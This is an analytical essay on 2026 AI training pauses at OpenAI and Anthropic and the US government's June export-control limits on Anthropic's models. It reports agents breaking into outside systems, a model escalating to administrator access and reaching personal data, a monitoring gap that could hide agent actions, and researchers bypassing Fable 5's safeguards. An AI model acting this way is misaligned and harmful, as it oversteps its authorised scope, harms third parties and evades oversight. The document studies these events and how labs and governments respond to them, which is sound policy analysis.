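The decision weakens the argument that good test results on one model justify training the next. On 1 September, OpenAI called Astra its "most aligned model to date" and said it was far more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to stay within its authorized scope. Before the end of the month, a newer version fell short on that trait.

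### What METR and Redwood Research reviewed

METR and Redwood Research, the safety groups that studied OpenAI's systems, did two separate pieces of work, the first of which concerned the July attack. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that two METR staff members and one from Redwood spent a total of six days at OpenAI to form an independent view of how the agents had behaved. They concentrated on 7 to 13 July. OpenAI had originally agreed to two days and invited them back twice when the first data proved inadequate. METR stated that OpenAI had made no redactions important to the report's conclusions beyond those the report noted.

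The second was a pilot review of the system OpenAI uses to monitor its agents. It ran from 21 July to 11 August, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. Each group sent one researcher, who had access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff. OpenAI escorted the researchers on site, and they could not take the devices it issued them out of the building.

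The evaluators found several vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary on 22 October. OpenAI had the right to redact sensitive information from the summary, and this time the evaluators couldn't independently disclose anything it removed.

METR and Redwood said they had not verified OpenAI's repairs. Their findings also describe the monitoring system as it was on or before 21 July, and OpenAI was already expanding it while they worked. The review is therefore good evidence that the monitoring had serious gaps during the July attack, but it doesn't show whether OpenAI had closed them by the time it restarted the large RL run on 28 August, or by 1 October.

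Neither project set out to check whether training had stopped. That was a missed opportunity, because the pilot review must have overlapped with the two-week RL pause, by about a week even if the pause began as late as 4 August. During the overlap, two outside researchers were working with OpenAI's internal code and staff, and they might have been able to confirm the pause if OpenAI had asked them to.

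### What the stops cost OpenAI

In August, before its September stop, OpenAI wrote that meeting its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", again without giving a figure. The claim is plausible, but the public evidence suggests that the cost was modest and is hard to separate from other costs.

The best evidence of delay concerns Astra. OpenAI says it delayed parts of the model's development and release. When the company restricted work on Astra in August, Axios noted that the release timing was already unclear. The rollout began on 3 September, 27 days after the restriction. Without a planned release date from before the July incident, nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether Astra was a month late or only a few days late.

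The large RL run was delayed by at most about 39 days. The loss was smaller than that delay suggests if OpenAI used the chips for other work, as it did with most of the chips freed from Astra-class RL in the week after 7 August. Some of the replacement work was presumably less valuable, or OpenAI would already have been doing it. Its researchers also kept using coding agents heavily. OpenAI reports that the median researcher went from modest use at the start of the year to daily use by mid-August, when many Astra workloads were still paused.

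The new monitoring may eventually be a greater burden than the pause that accompanied it. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed for the inference being monitored, though this varies widely between workloads. If a lab has a fixed supply of computing for monitored inference, every 100 units of useful inference now require 120 units, so its output falls by one-sixth. After 84 days, the lab has lost as much inference as it would have by stopping for 14 days.

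OpenAI's actual loss builds up more slowly, because it was already monitoring its frontier RL runs to some extent, so not all of the 20% is new, and because training also uses compute for tasks other than inference. But the loss from a permanent safeguard keeps growing after a two-week pause would have ended. This gives some support to the labs' talk of pacing, since a slowdown can hold back research without ever stopping a run.

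OpenAI's rivals carried on during its 11-day stop in September, releasing Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. These launches came from earlier work, so they don't measure what OpenAI lost by stopping, but they show why it might have worried about losing customers. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra may have cost more in sales than the stop did, but OpenAI shelved the model because of how it performed in tests, so any lost sales shouldn't be counted as a cost of the training pause.

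### How the stops fare on the five-part test

There is little reason to doubt that the stops happened. OpenAI named a particular run and the day it restarted, described specific changes to its research systems, and admitted failures that it could have described more vaguely. But the stops clearly fail four of the five parts of the test for a joint halt forced from outside, and the September stop passes the fifth only if it covered pretraining.

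The answer to the first question is no for all four stops, because OpenAI stopped on its own. When OpenAI disclosed the August pause, Axios reported Anthropic's view that Anthropic's own guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause. No rival announced a stop to all its frontier training alongside OpenAI in August or September.

On the second question, the August stops covered only some RL training. The September stop was the broadest of the four. It fails if pretraining continued, and might pass if "all other training" meant what it appears to mean. OpenAI could resolve this by saying whether a large pretraining run was under way on 20 September and, if so, what happened to it.

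The third question is the easiest to answer. The longest hold on a large run lasted at most about 39 days and the September stop lasted 11, so neither reached 90 days. The test doesn't allow adding them together, but even their total would be at most about 50 days.

OpenAI attributed the four stops to its own security failures and its models' capabilities, and it chose when to stop and restart. There is no public sign that officials or a cloud provider forced any of the stops.

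OpenAI could easily have done better on the fifth question, outside confirmation. METR and Redwood already had people inside the company that summer. They could have briefly stated when RL on the deployment models stopped and resumed without revealing anything about how OpenAI trains its models. OpenAI's own statements are the only evidence for the dates and scope of all four stops.

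## Anthropic's training stops and its delayed next model

Before Anthropic held back any training in 2026, it had given up a written promise to do so. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, sorted AI models into risk levels and set safeguards for each. Anthropic tested new models for dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, to decide their level. Anthropic pledged that if it couldn't provide the safeguards a level required, it would pause development until it could.

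Anthropic's 2023 policy set conditions on training as well as releases, though journalists often described it as a pledge about releases. TIME's *Inside Anthropic*, from 2024, called it a promise not to release AIs above certain capability levels without strong enough safety measures. A lab can keep a promise only about releases by withholding a finished model while it trains the next one. But according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, Anthropic also promised that before it trained a level 3 model, it would define the capabilities that would put a model at level 4 and the tests that would show when a model was getting close to them.

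In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model with level 3 protections, without first publishing the detailed warning tests. A spokesperson told Obsolete that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and pointed to an October 2024 revision. By that account, Anthropic changed the condition about seven months before the release. The company also said that its current policy contained capability thresholds for level 4.

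Version 3.0 of the policy took effect on 24 February 2026 and dropped the general pledge to pause. Semafor reported that Anthropic wanted to avoid slowing its development. The company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. This makes sense if a pause by a lab without a lead only changes which lab reaches a given capability first.

An appendix still contains a narrower duty. If Anthropic has a significant lead, it must delay development and deployment as needed until it either has a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk or loses the lead. If it were two months ahead and its rivals kept working, the duty would end after a pause of about two months, even if the risk remained. Amodei thinks American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.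 If he is right, the policy would seldom require a stop of more than 90 days.

### The pauses after the July incidents

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three outside organisations during cybersecurity tests. Staff found the break-ins by reviewing 141,000 test runs, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the models were deliberately run without cyber safeguards, and that a misconfigured third-party test environment let them reach the internet. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online in one of the institute's own tests, in which the model was meant to have internet access.

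Anthropic later gave investors more detail. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* describes an early version of a model that kept working on an impossible task. The model found a stored password, used it to gain administrator access to another party's system, changed settings there and reached someone's personal data.

Anthropic stopped outside cyber evaluations of its pre-release models on 23 July, a week before it told the public about the break-ins. It also briefly stopped its own tests. A lab can keep training a model without testing it, though it then knows less about the model.

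Accounts differ on when the outside tests resumed. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reports that Anthropic was lifting the pause in its 31 August post, which would make it 39 days long. Gizmodo reports that the post gave no end date for the pause. Both could be right if Anthropic had decided to resume but was waiting for testers to meet its new rules.

The pause that did affect training concerned RL environments, which are practice settings for a model, such as a simulated computer network with a task and an automatic scorer. If a model can raise its score by cheating, RL will train it to cheat. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both traced part of the problem to their environments. Anthropic also found that Mythos 5 had kept believing it was in a simulation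 after seeing evidence that it was on the live internet.

For several weeks, Anthropic paused its higher-risk environments for pre-release models. By 31 August most RL had resumed, according to OODA Loop, but some high-risk environments would stay closed until staff reviewed them by hand or updated the monitoring tools. Nolan writes that Anthropic "paused training of unreleased models", which is broader than what the company described.

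Some of those environments may well have stayed closed for more than 90 days. They would have passed that mark on 22 October if they closed on 23 July along with the outside tests, or on 9 November if they closed as late as 10 August. Anthropic has given no public date for reopening them. It wrote in a later assessment that it was working to "fix and remove" environments that encourage misaligned behaviour, so some may never reopen.

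Training would continue even if a lab permanently closed some of its environments. If a lab trains a model in 1,000 environments and closes the 50 that involve breaking into computers, it can still teach the model programming and mathematics in the other 950, and use the spare chips to train it more in those. The next model might be worse at hacking, but it would probably be better at nearly everything else.

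For part of the summer, Anthropic and OpenAI were probably both holding back some RL, although there is no sign that they had agreed to. OpenAI's two-week pause fell between 20 July and 18 August, and its hold on a large RL run lasted until 28 August. The public couldn't have known about the overlap at the time, because Anthropic did not disclose its RL pause until 13 days after OpenAI announced its own on 18 August. Anthropic's pause was probably in force on the day of OpenAI's announcement, when its stated view was that its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause.

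Roon, a pseudonymous AI commentator, suggested that the two companies' pauses were a success for the employees' letter, and asked labs to act "proactively" next time. The letter appeared on 28 July, five days after Anthropic stopped the outside tests, so it can't have caused that stop. It may have influenced the RL pause, but the break-ins alone were enough reason to pause.

### The run that moved to January

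Anthropic's other stop was a delay to a training run that had not begun. In its prospectus of 26 October, the company told investors that it had delayed pretraining a new frontier model for more than a month. On 30 November, Amodei said the start had moved from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Customers can still use the current Claude models, as Rojas (2026) notes in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*.

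Anthropic's stated reason in October was that it wanted better protection against the theft of its weights and other intellectual property. In November, Amodei added that the company wanted to improve the model's alignment.

Both aims give a lab some reason to delay pretraining in particular. Once a run begins, someone could steal the partly trained weights from the cluster. Mynavi News reports that Anthropic has begun to require tightly restricted clusters for training and running its most sensitive models. Building such a cluster before a run is presumably easier than moving the run halfway through. Anthropic is also revising its pretraining data to improve alignment, and better data will help more if the model learns from it from the start.

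Amodei denied that the delay was a response to any safety or security incident, or to a credible concern that one had occurred. That denial does not cover weaknesses that nobody had exploited. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that the company had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, a number Amodei called representative of what AI tools were finding across the industry. Anthropic could therefore have learned worrying things about its defences and still truthfully call the delay proactive.

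The company had already moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security projects, mostly from its RL, pretraining and inference teams. In November it was moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical leads. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by thezvi, says Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September. The second group is therefore about 2% of the company, though it must be a larger share of the teams it left.

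An earlier reassignment of about 150 product engineers began in April, so it was not a response to the July incidents or the delay. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) adds that product teams stopped developing new features and that each reassigned team had to meet security criteria before going back.

The smaller-scale research that continues will recover some, but far from all, of the lost time, according to a footnote that Profile's *Anthropic отложит подготовку новой ИИ-модели минимум на шесть недель* reports. If it recovered a third, the next model would be four weeks late instead of six.

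Amodei wrote that Anthropic could extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January" (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). The run can therefore start whenever Anthropic itself is satisfied.

### How far six weeks is from 90 days

The six-week delay is 42 days, so it would have to last at least 49 days longer to exceed 90. If the delay is exactly six weeks, the run must have been due between 20 and 30 November, because 42 days from any earlier date would end before January. Another 49 days would move the start to between 19 February and 1 March 2027.

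But six weeks is a minimum, and Amodei gave only months, not exact dates. A run that was due on 1 November and starts on 31 January would be 91 days late. The announced delay could therefore just exceed 90 days without being extended, though "at least six weeks" would be an odd way to describe it, and it would still be a delay rather than a halt.

Amodei calls six weeks "substantial" because the competitors are so close. If Anthropic led its nearest American rival by three months, losing six weeks would erase nearly half that lead. He puts the gap between American and Chinese models at six to 12 months at most, and six weeks is about 12% to 23% of that.

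METR's work gives him some support. After reviewing Anthropic's internal data, METR estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, six weeks of lost progress equals about 12 weeks at the previous year's pace. Tech Trenches gives METR's range as 1.3 to 3 times, which would change the 12 weeks to roughly 8 to 18. These figures overstate the loss, because delaying one run does not stop all progress.

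The same estimate can also make Anthropic's restraint look small. METR studied the company from 12 August to 29 October, soon after the break-ins, and still found it moving much faster than the year before. The summer's pauses can only have reduced a rapid acceleration slightly.

Amodei calls pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable in the same essay in which he announces the delay. The two positions are consistent, since delaying one run slows development rather than pausing it. He gives three reasons against a pause: authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits of AI are great, and he believes AI can be built safely. The first is a strong reason against a long stop by Anthropic alone, but it would lose most of its force if China joined the stop and others could verify it. The benefits of AI would be a reason against any pause.

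thezvi therefore wants Amodei to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included all the relevant parties. He also complains that Amodei, who promises to stop if he comes to believe that AI can't be built safely, never explains how he would find that out. These are fair questions, since a promise to stop is worth little if nobody knows what evidence would trigger it.

The delay is somewhat at odds with what Anthropic told investors. thezvi reads the prospectus as saying that, apart from admitting embedded evaluators, Anthropic will not pace itself unless the rest of the industry does too. But the same document disclosed a delay that Anthropic chose on its own. Perhaps the company is willing to lose weeks on its own but would rather not give up its whole lead, although version 3.0 of its policy could require it to.

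### Whether the run would have started in November

Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date, and the run might have started late anyway. A large run needs chips, data and code to be ready at the same time, and a planned date doesn't show that they would have been.

Anthropic's security work makes this harder to judge. If the restricted cluster for the next model was not going to be finished until late December, Anthropic could truthfully say that it had delayed the run for security, but its own rules would have prevented a November start anyway. Axios also reported at the start of September that pretraining researchers had been working on safeguards and security, which would tend to slow preparations for the next run. In both cases the delay would have a real safety cause, but Anthropic would have made the decision that led to it months earlier, when it tightened its rules or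 moved its staff. But if the chips were late, Anthropic would be taking credit for a delay that its supplier caused.

Tech Trenches is also suspicious of the timing. The delay was presented as a risk to investors before Anthropic's stock-market listing on 19 November, then as an act of safety leadership 11 days after it. The shares rose 15.9% on the day of the essay, according to WPXI, but the index provider MSCI was adding the stock to its global indexes that day, which forced some funds to buy. The rise is therefore weak evidence of how investors viewed the essay or the delay.

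Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the non-profit Guidelight AI Standards, had a more constructive criticism of the summer's pauses, telling Nolan that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of ad hoc decisions. The pretraining delay is a little better in this respect, because Anthropic announced it while it was still in force and gave a new starting month. The company disclosed its RL pause only after most RL had resumed.

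### Held releases and a 14-day wait

Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until it improves its misuse classifiers, programs that detect attempts to use a model for harm. Amodei wrote that they "were not yet at the standard" that more capable models require. Johnson confuses this pause with the pretraining delay and describes the six weeks as a delay to the model's release. Amodei gave the six-week figure for pretraining and did not say how long the release pause would last.

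It isn't clear when the hold began. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* notes that Anthropic kept releasing models in the preceding months, including updates to its Mythos and Fable lines. The latest of these came out on 9 November. Either the hold began after that and had lasted at most 24 days by 3 December, or it doesn't cover such updates.

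Anthropic has delayed a release before. It was still holding back the first version of Claude when OpenAI launched ChatGPT in 2022, and TIME judged that the decision likely cost Anthropic billions of dollars. Amodei had wanted to avoid triggering a race, but the race began anyway. "I suspect it was the right thing to do," he said two years later, though he added that it wasn't totally clear-cut. The episode is evidence that Anthropic will accept a large loss to be cautious, and that its rivals may not wait.

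The 14-day wait begins when Anthropic finishes training a model that "advances the frontier", a phrase Lotz quotes. During the wait, staff can't use the model in research meant to make future models more capable, but they can use it for security and safety research if Anthropic has confirmed that it is safe to use internally. This gives people time to study a model before staff use it to build its successor. Amodei describes the wait as an experiment and, according to UNN, may lengthen it. He wants the law to require a much longer one.

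The rule should delay Anthropic's research by much less than 14 days each time, because staff can keep using the previous model. If the new model made capabilities research 10% faster than the old one did, two weeks without it would set that research back by about 1.4 days. The delay grows with the speedup, so the rule would matter most for the kind of model that Amodei fears, one that greatly speeds up the building of the next.

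Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic itself decides what counts as capabilities work, and that Amodei's essay does not mention anyone logging which jobs use the new model. Even an honest outsider would find it hard to separate safety work from capabilities work. For example, a researcher who uses the model to find flaws in RL environments is doing safety work, but better environments will probably make the next model more capable too.

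### Anthropic's stops on the five-part test

Only two of these measures, the pause in RL environments and the pretraining delay, held back training. The RL pause comes closest to meeting the first question's criteria, because OpenAI was probably holding back some RL at the same time. No other lab joined Anthropic's pretraining delay.

Both fail the second question. Anthropic paused some RL in the summer and put off pretraining in November, but each time it announced no stop to the other kind of training. A lab that stopped RL and pretraining at once would come much closer to a halt.

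On the third question, the delay had lasted between three and 32 days by 3 December, depending on when in November the run was due. Some RL environments may have been closed for more than 90 days by then, but most RL had resumed by the end of August.

Anthropic publicly attributed the RL pause to the July incidents and the delay to security and alignment. It chose both, and there is no public sign that a government or cloud provider forced either, so both fail the fourth question.

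The fifth question is the one Anthropic could still help answer. It disclosed the delay in its prospectus, but no outsider has confirmed the dates. METR's researchers were studying the company when it filed the prospectus, but they were measuring how fast its models were improving, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. Anthropic now has evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture working inside the company, according to Johnson. If it showed them the original schedule, they could say whether a run was due in November and, in January, whether it had begun.

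## US government limits on model access in June 2026

In June 2026, before either company's summer stops, the US government limited who could use the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI. It ordered Anthropic to block foreign nationals from using two models, and it asked OpenAI to offer another only to customers whose names OpenAI had shared with officials. The limits overlapped for five days. No known event comes closer to a government restricting several frontier labs at once, but both limits applied to finished models.

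### The letter of 12 June

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for the general public and had classifiers that block dangerous cybersecurity requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners who used it to defend computer systems. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick.

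Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) quotes the main terms. Anthropic needed a licence to export either model to any other country or to give any "foreign person" access to it, even inside the United States. The requirement would last "until further notice", and Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties for breaking it. Anthropic could have applied for licences to serve particular foreign users, but it had none that evening, so in practice the letter was a ban.

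The letter left Americans in the United States free to use both models. But Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, as it explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). An internet address might show that a user is in Chicago, but not whether she is American or Canadian. Many requests also come from other companies' software, which may have foreign users, as the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes. Anthropic switched off both models for every customer within hours, but its other models stayed available.

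### When access counts as an export

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department require a single company to get a licence for certain exports without first making a public rule. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), the department had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation on exports that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown found no precedent for using these grounds to require a licence for every foreign person worldwide.

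The letter could apply inside the United States because of the "deemed export" doctrine. Under the regulations, if a company releases controlled technology to a foreign person on American soil, that counts as an export to the person's home country. For example, if a Canadian engineer at Anthropic's San Francisco office opened a file containing a controlled model's weights, the law could treat this as Anthropic sending the file to Canada. US citizens and lawful permanent residents don't count as foreign persons.

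The doctrine fits an engineer who has the weights much better than a customer, who sends a question and receives an answer without seeing them. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat that exchange as a release of the model's technology. The Commerce Department's past positions support this objection. In 2016 it said that potential access to a technology is not a release, and in three earlier opinions it had concluded that using software remotely is not an export if no source code or technology is transferred.

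The government's best counterargument is probably distillation, in which someone trains one model on another's answers to a huge number of questions. Anthropic itself has complained that foreign labs copy its models' abilities this way. The Harvard essay responds by comparing distillation to reconstructing source code from object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. Engineers can do this laboriously, yet the regulations exclude object code from deemed exports. The comparison is reasonable, but it depends on distillation being similarly laborious.

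Rozenshtein suggests that a model's answers might be controlled technology if they contain information needed for, for example, cyberattack tools. That would justify controls on dangerous answers, but Lutnick's letter also stopped foreign customers from using Fable 5 for harmless tasks such as tidying a spreadsheet.

On 23 June Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the directive, arguing among other things that it exceeded the government's powers. Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement a week later.

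### How Anthropic got its models back

The government acted after learning of a report by researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic and one of its cloud providers. The researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

David Sacks, giving the government's account, said officials had then asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and that the company had refused. Anthropic said officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow problem. It later reported that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could reproduce the exploit.

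Anthropic's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department on 15 June. Lutnick partly relented on 26 June. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), his second letter let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to a list of organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees. He kept the right to change the list at any time, and the controls on Fable 5 remained.

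Mythos 5 came back before Fable 5, although it had fewer safeguards. This order makes more sense if officials were mainly worried about who was using the models than if they thought the underlying model was too dangerous to use. Mythos 5 went to known defenders of computer systems, whereas anyone could sign up for Fable 5.

Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. The licence requirement had lasted 18 days, and Fable 5 had been unavailable for 19.

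Anthropic had trained a new classifier that, by its own account, blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. The classifier also interrupts harmless coding requests more often. The company made four broader commitments:

- It will give government testers early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with their safeguards.
- It will quickly tell officials about serious ways around its safeguards and patterns of misuse.
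- It will set up teams for joint research with the government and supply computing power for it.
- It will work with officials and other labs on a shared, voluntary standard for security and evaluation.

Anthropic says these commitments combine existing work with new proposals, so it is hard to tell how much it gave up to get the controls lifted. None of the commitments limits training. The government still had influence after the licence requirement ended, since Anthropic was still coordinating with officials over which other partners should get Mythos 5.

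### The request to OpenAI

While Fable 5 was still offline, OpenAI was preparing to release GPT-5.6, whose most powerful version is called Sol. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology policy, had asked the company to limit the rollout. Gold's *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* reported that a source told CNN both OpenAI and the administration considered the model "on par" with Mythos.

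OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June it opened a preview to roughly 20 customers (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*). Altman told staff in a memo obtained by The Information that the government would be "approving access customer by customer". OpenAI's executives told WIRED that they sent the government a list of customers and received feedback on it, but they couldn't share how officials made their decisions (*OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them*).

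OpenAI objected publicly in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), writing that such a process should not become the long-term default and that it was cooperating because this seemed the best path to a wider release. It also gave its own reason for a phased release, which was that it was uncertain how people might use a much more capable model. OpenAI might therefore have started with a small group even without the request, and nobody outside the company knows how much of the 13-day wait before the general release on 9 July was due to the request.

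On 8 July, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had lifted its restrictions on GPT-5.6. A White House official denied that the administration had given OpenAI any approval, saying, "No such permission is required or granted." The official said the timing and scope of releases were entirely up to the companies.

This may well be right as a matter of law, since OpenAI had received a request rather than an order, but it is hard to reconcile with Altman's memo or the list of customers. OpenAI also had reason to fear refusing. Two weeks before the preview, the Commerce Department had effectively shut down two models from a company that, according to the government, had turned down a request. OpenAI did have a motive to blame officials for a delay that would annoy customers, but Altman was describing a procedure that his own staff had to carry out.

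### A voluntary review of up to 30 days

The official also cited *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), an executive order that President Trump had signed on 2 June. The order gave agencies 60 days to design a review of the most capable models. The director of the National Security Agency would use classified tests of cyberattack capabilities to decide which models were "covered frontier models". Developers could then voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and could work with officials to choose those partners.

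Under the order's text, the 30-day review period comes before release to trusted partners, so the public could wait longer than 30 days. News reports often describe it as coming before public release. An earlier draft would have allowed up to 90 days, while some industry officials wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Even a 90-day review would have delayed only a model's release, not training.

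The official told Axios that the order bars any mandatory licensing of model releases, but the text is narrower. It says that "nothing in this section" authorises a mandatory licence for developing or releasing AI models. Agencies therefore cannot use the review as a licensing scheme, but they keep their powers under other laws. The Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days after Trump signed the order.

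Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the department's export-control bureau, explicitly linked the two in July. He told a House committee that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they didn't follow the order's voluntary route, according to S&P Global (2026). A lab that volunteers after hearing this is acting partly under pressure.

### Whether research stopped

Lutnick's first letter also applied to Anthropic's foreign employees, who lost access to Mythos 5 for two weeks, so it could have disrupted research as well as sales. Fable 5 stayed restricted for four more days, but this probably mattered little to researchers who could use Mythos 5 again.

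There is no public sign that the letter interrupted a training run, and neither of Anthropic's two main statements on the episode mentions an interruption. The letter named only Mythos and Fable, so foreign employees could presumably keep working on separate models, and they could still use Claude Opus 4.8 as a coding agent. Foreign staff who worked directly on the restricted models' weights would have been affected much more.

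Using an older coding agent for two weeks probably caused only a small loss, and the same should be true of Anthropic's later 14-day wait. The letter also applied only to foreign staff.

Some technical work continued. Anthropic trained its new classifier during the suspension, and its *Newsroom* lists the launch of another model, Claude Sonnet 5, beside the announcement of Fable 5's return. This is weak evidence about frontier training, since a classifier is a much smaller system and a launch reflects earlier work. It does ease a worry Rozenshtein raised, that the order might bar the researchers needed to fix the flaw, because even if it did, their colleagues were able to do the work.

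OpenAI's preview restricted customers' access to GPT-5.6 but had no stated effect on the company's own use of it. That was a serious gap, because GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the models that broke into Hugging Face during OpenAI's internal test in July, and checking the names of outside customers could not have prevented the break-in.

### What an order to stop training would have to say

An order that produced a halt would have to differ from Lutnick's letter in several ways.

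1. It would have to prohibit training. The letter restricted only the transfer of models and access to them.
2. It would have to cover models that don't exist yet, for example by setting a limit in FLOP on new pretraining runs and another on RL. The letter named two finished models.
3. It would have to apply to all of a lab's staff, including Americans, and to any contractor or foreign office that could continue the run.
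4. It would have to bind several labs from about the same date.
5. It would have to stay in force for more than 90 days. If a lab could end the order by fixing one flaw, it might be training again within three weeks.

An export-control order could go partway to a training halt by requiring a licence before any foreign person worked with a new model's training code or partly trained weights. On the night of the directive, Albergotti (2026) wrote in *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* that the long-sought "pause" may have happened. He argued that if the same rule applied to every lab, developing frontier models might become illegal because so many foreigners work on them.

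He was right that such a rule would be very disruptive, but a lab could still train with a team of citizens and permanent residents. A lab that lost a third of its research staff would work more slowly and might postpone its next run. A run already under way could probably continue if enough of the remaining staff knew how to fix failures. Officials would probably need a different law to stop Americans from training models inside the United States, since export controls govern transfers to foreigners.

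### Speed and explanation

The case for acting quickly is that information a model has already released can't be taken back. If foreign hackers could use Fable 5 to build a working cyberweapon, each day of consultation would have given them another day to build one. Loveless, in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, calls a sweeping suspension the conservative choice because it stops the export first and leaves the technical argument for later. The government also presented the order as temporary. InfoQ (2026) quotes Sacks as saying that the administration wanted Anthropic to fix the problem and the model to return "as soon as possible".

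An "is informed" letter suits this kind of emergency. Kessler told Congress that the department didn't need the review by other departments that a licence application would get, and none took place. If the government was wrong, Anthropic and its customers would lose some weeks of access, which is a real but recoverable harm.

Officials never showed the public that there was an emergency. Freifeld of Reuters reported that Lutnick warned in a letter of an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or elsewhere would get the models. But that warning closely follows the legal standard he had to meet, and Anthropic said the letter gave no specific details of the concern. Alex Stamos, a cybersecurity expert at Stanford, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and found no risk beyond those that other publicly available models pose.

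Kessler said the department had relied on its own evaluation of the risks, and pointed to its Center for AI Standards and Innovation as the office that makes such assessments. Anthropic says the center's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and considered them extraordinarily strong. That is Anthropic's summary, and strong safeguards can still have a serious flaw. But if that summary is accurate, the department should explain why it overrode its own testers' impression.

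Officials also treated similar models differently. Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* (2026) noted that OpenAI met far less political resistance when it released an update to a cybersecurity model that rivalled Mythos, ten days after the order against Anthropic. Some observers suspected retaliation because Anthropic was already in court with the administration over the Pentagon's decision to label it a national security risk. The later request to OpenAI weakens that suspicion somewhat, though officials negotiated a preview with OpenAI after threatening Anthropic with prosecution.

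Four members of the House, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions on 18 June. They asked what evidence he had, whether officials had first invited Anthropic to fix the problem, what would get the order lifted and whether other labs should expect similar letters (*Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026). A lab needs answers to questions like these to comply. Anthropic could guess that it had to block Amazon's technique, but it had no published standard for how well.

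Anthropic did not dispute that the government should be able to block dangerous releases. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) asked for a transparent, fair statutory process grounded in technical facts. It also warned that applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments", since no lab can make a model that is impossible to trick.

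The government could suspend a model quickly, even on a Friday night, and still be required to give the company its evidence within a few days. If it did not, the order would lapse. This would have added little work for officials in June, when they were already meeting Anthropic almost daily. Clear reasons would matter even more for an order to stop training, because a lab would have to leave expensive chips idle for months and would probably fight an order it thought arbitrary.

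### The June limits on the five-part test

The three models' restrictions compare as follows.

| | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of limit | Export-control order | Export-control order | White House request |
| Who could still use it | No customers | No customers, then approved organisations from 26 June | About 20 customers at first |
| Start | 12 June | 12 June | 26 June |
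| End | Order lifted 30 June; access back 1 July | Order lifted 30 June; wider access still under discussion | General release 9 July |
| Known effect on training | None | None | None |

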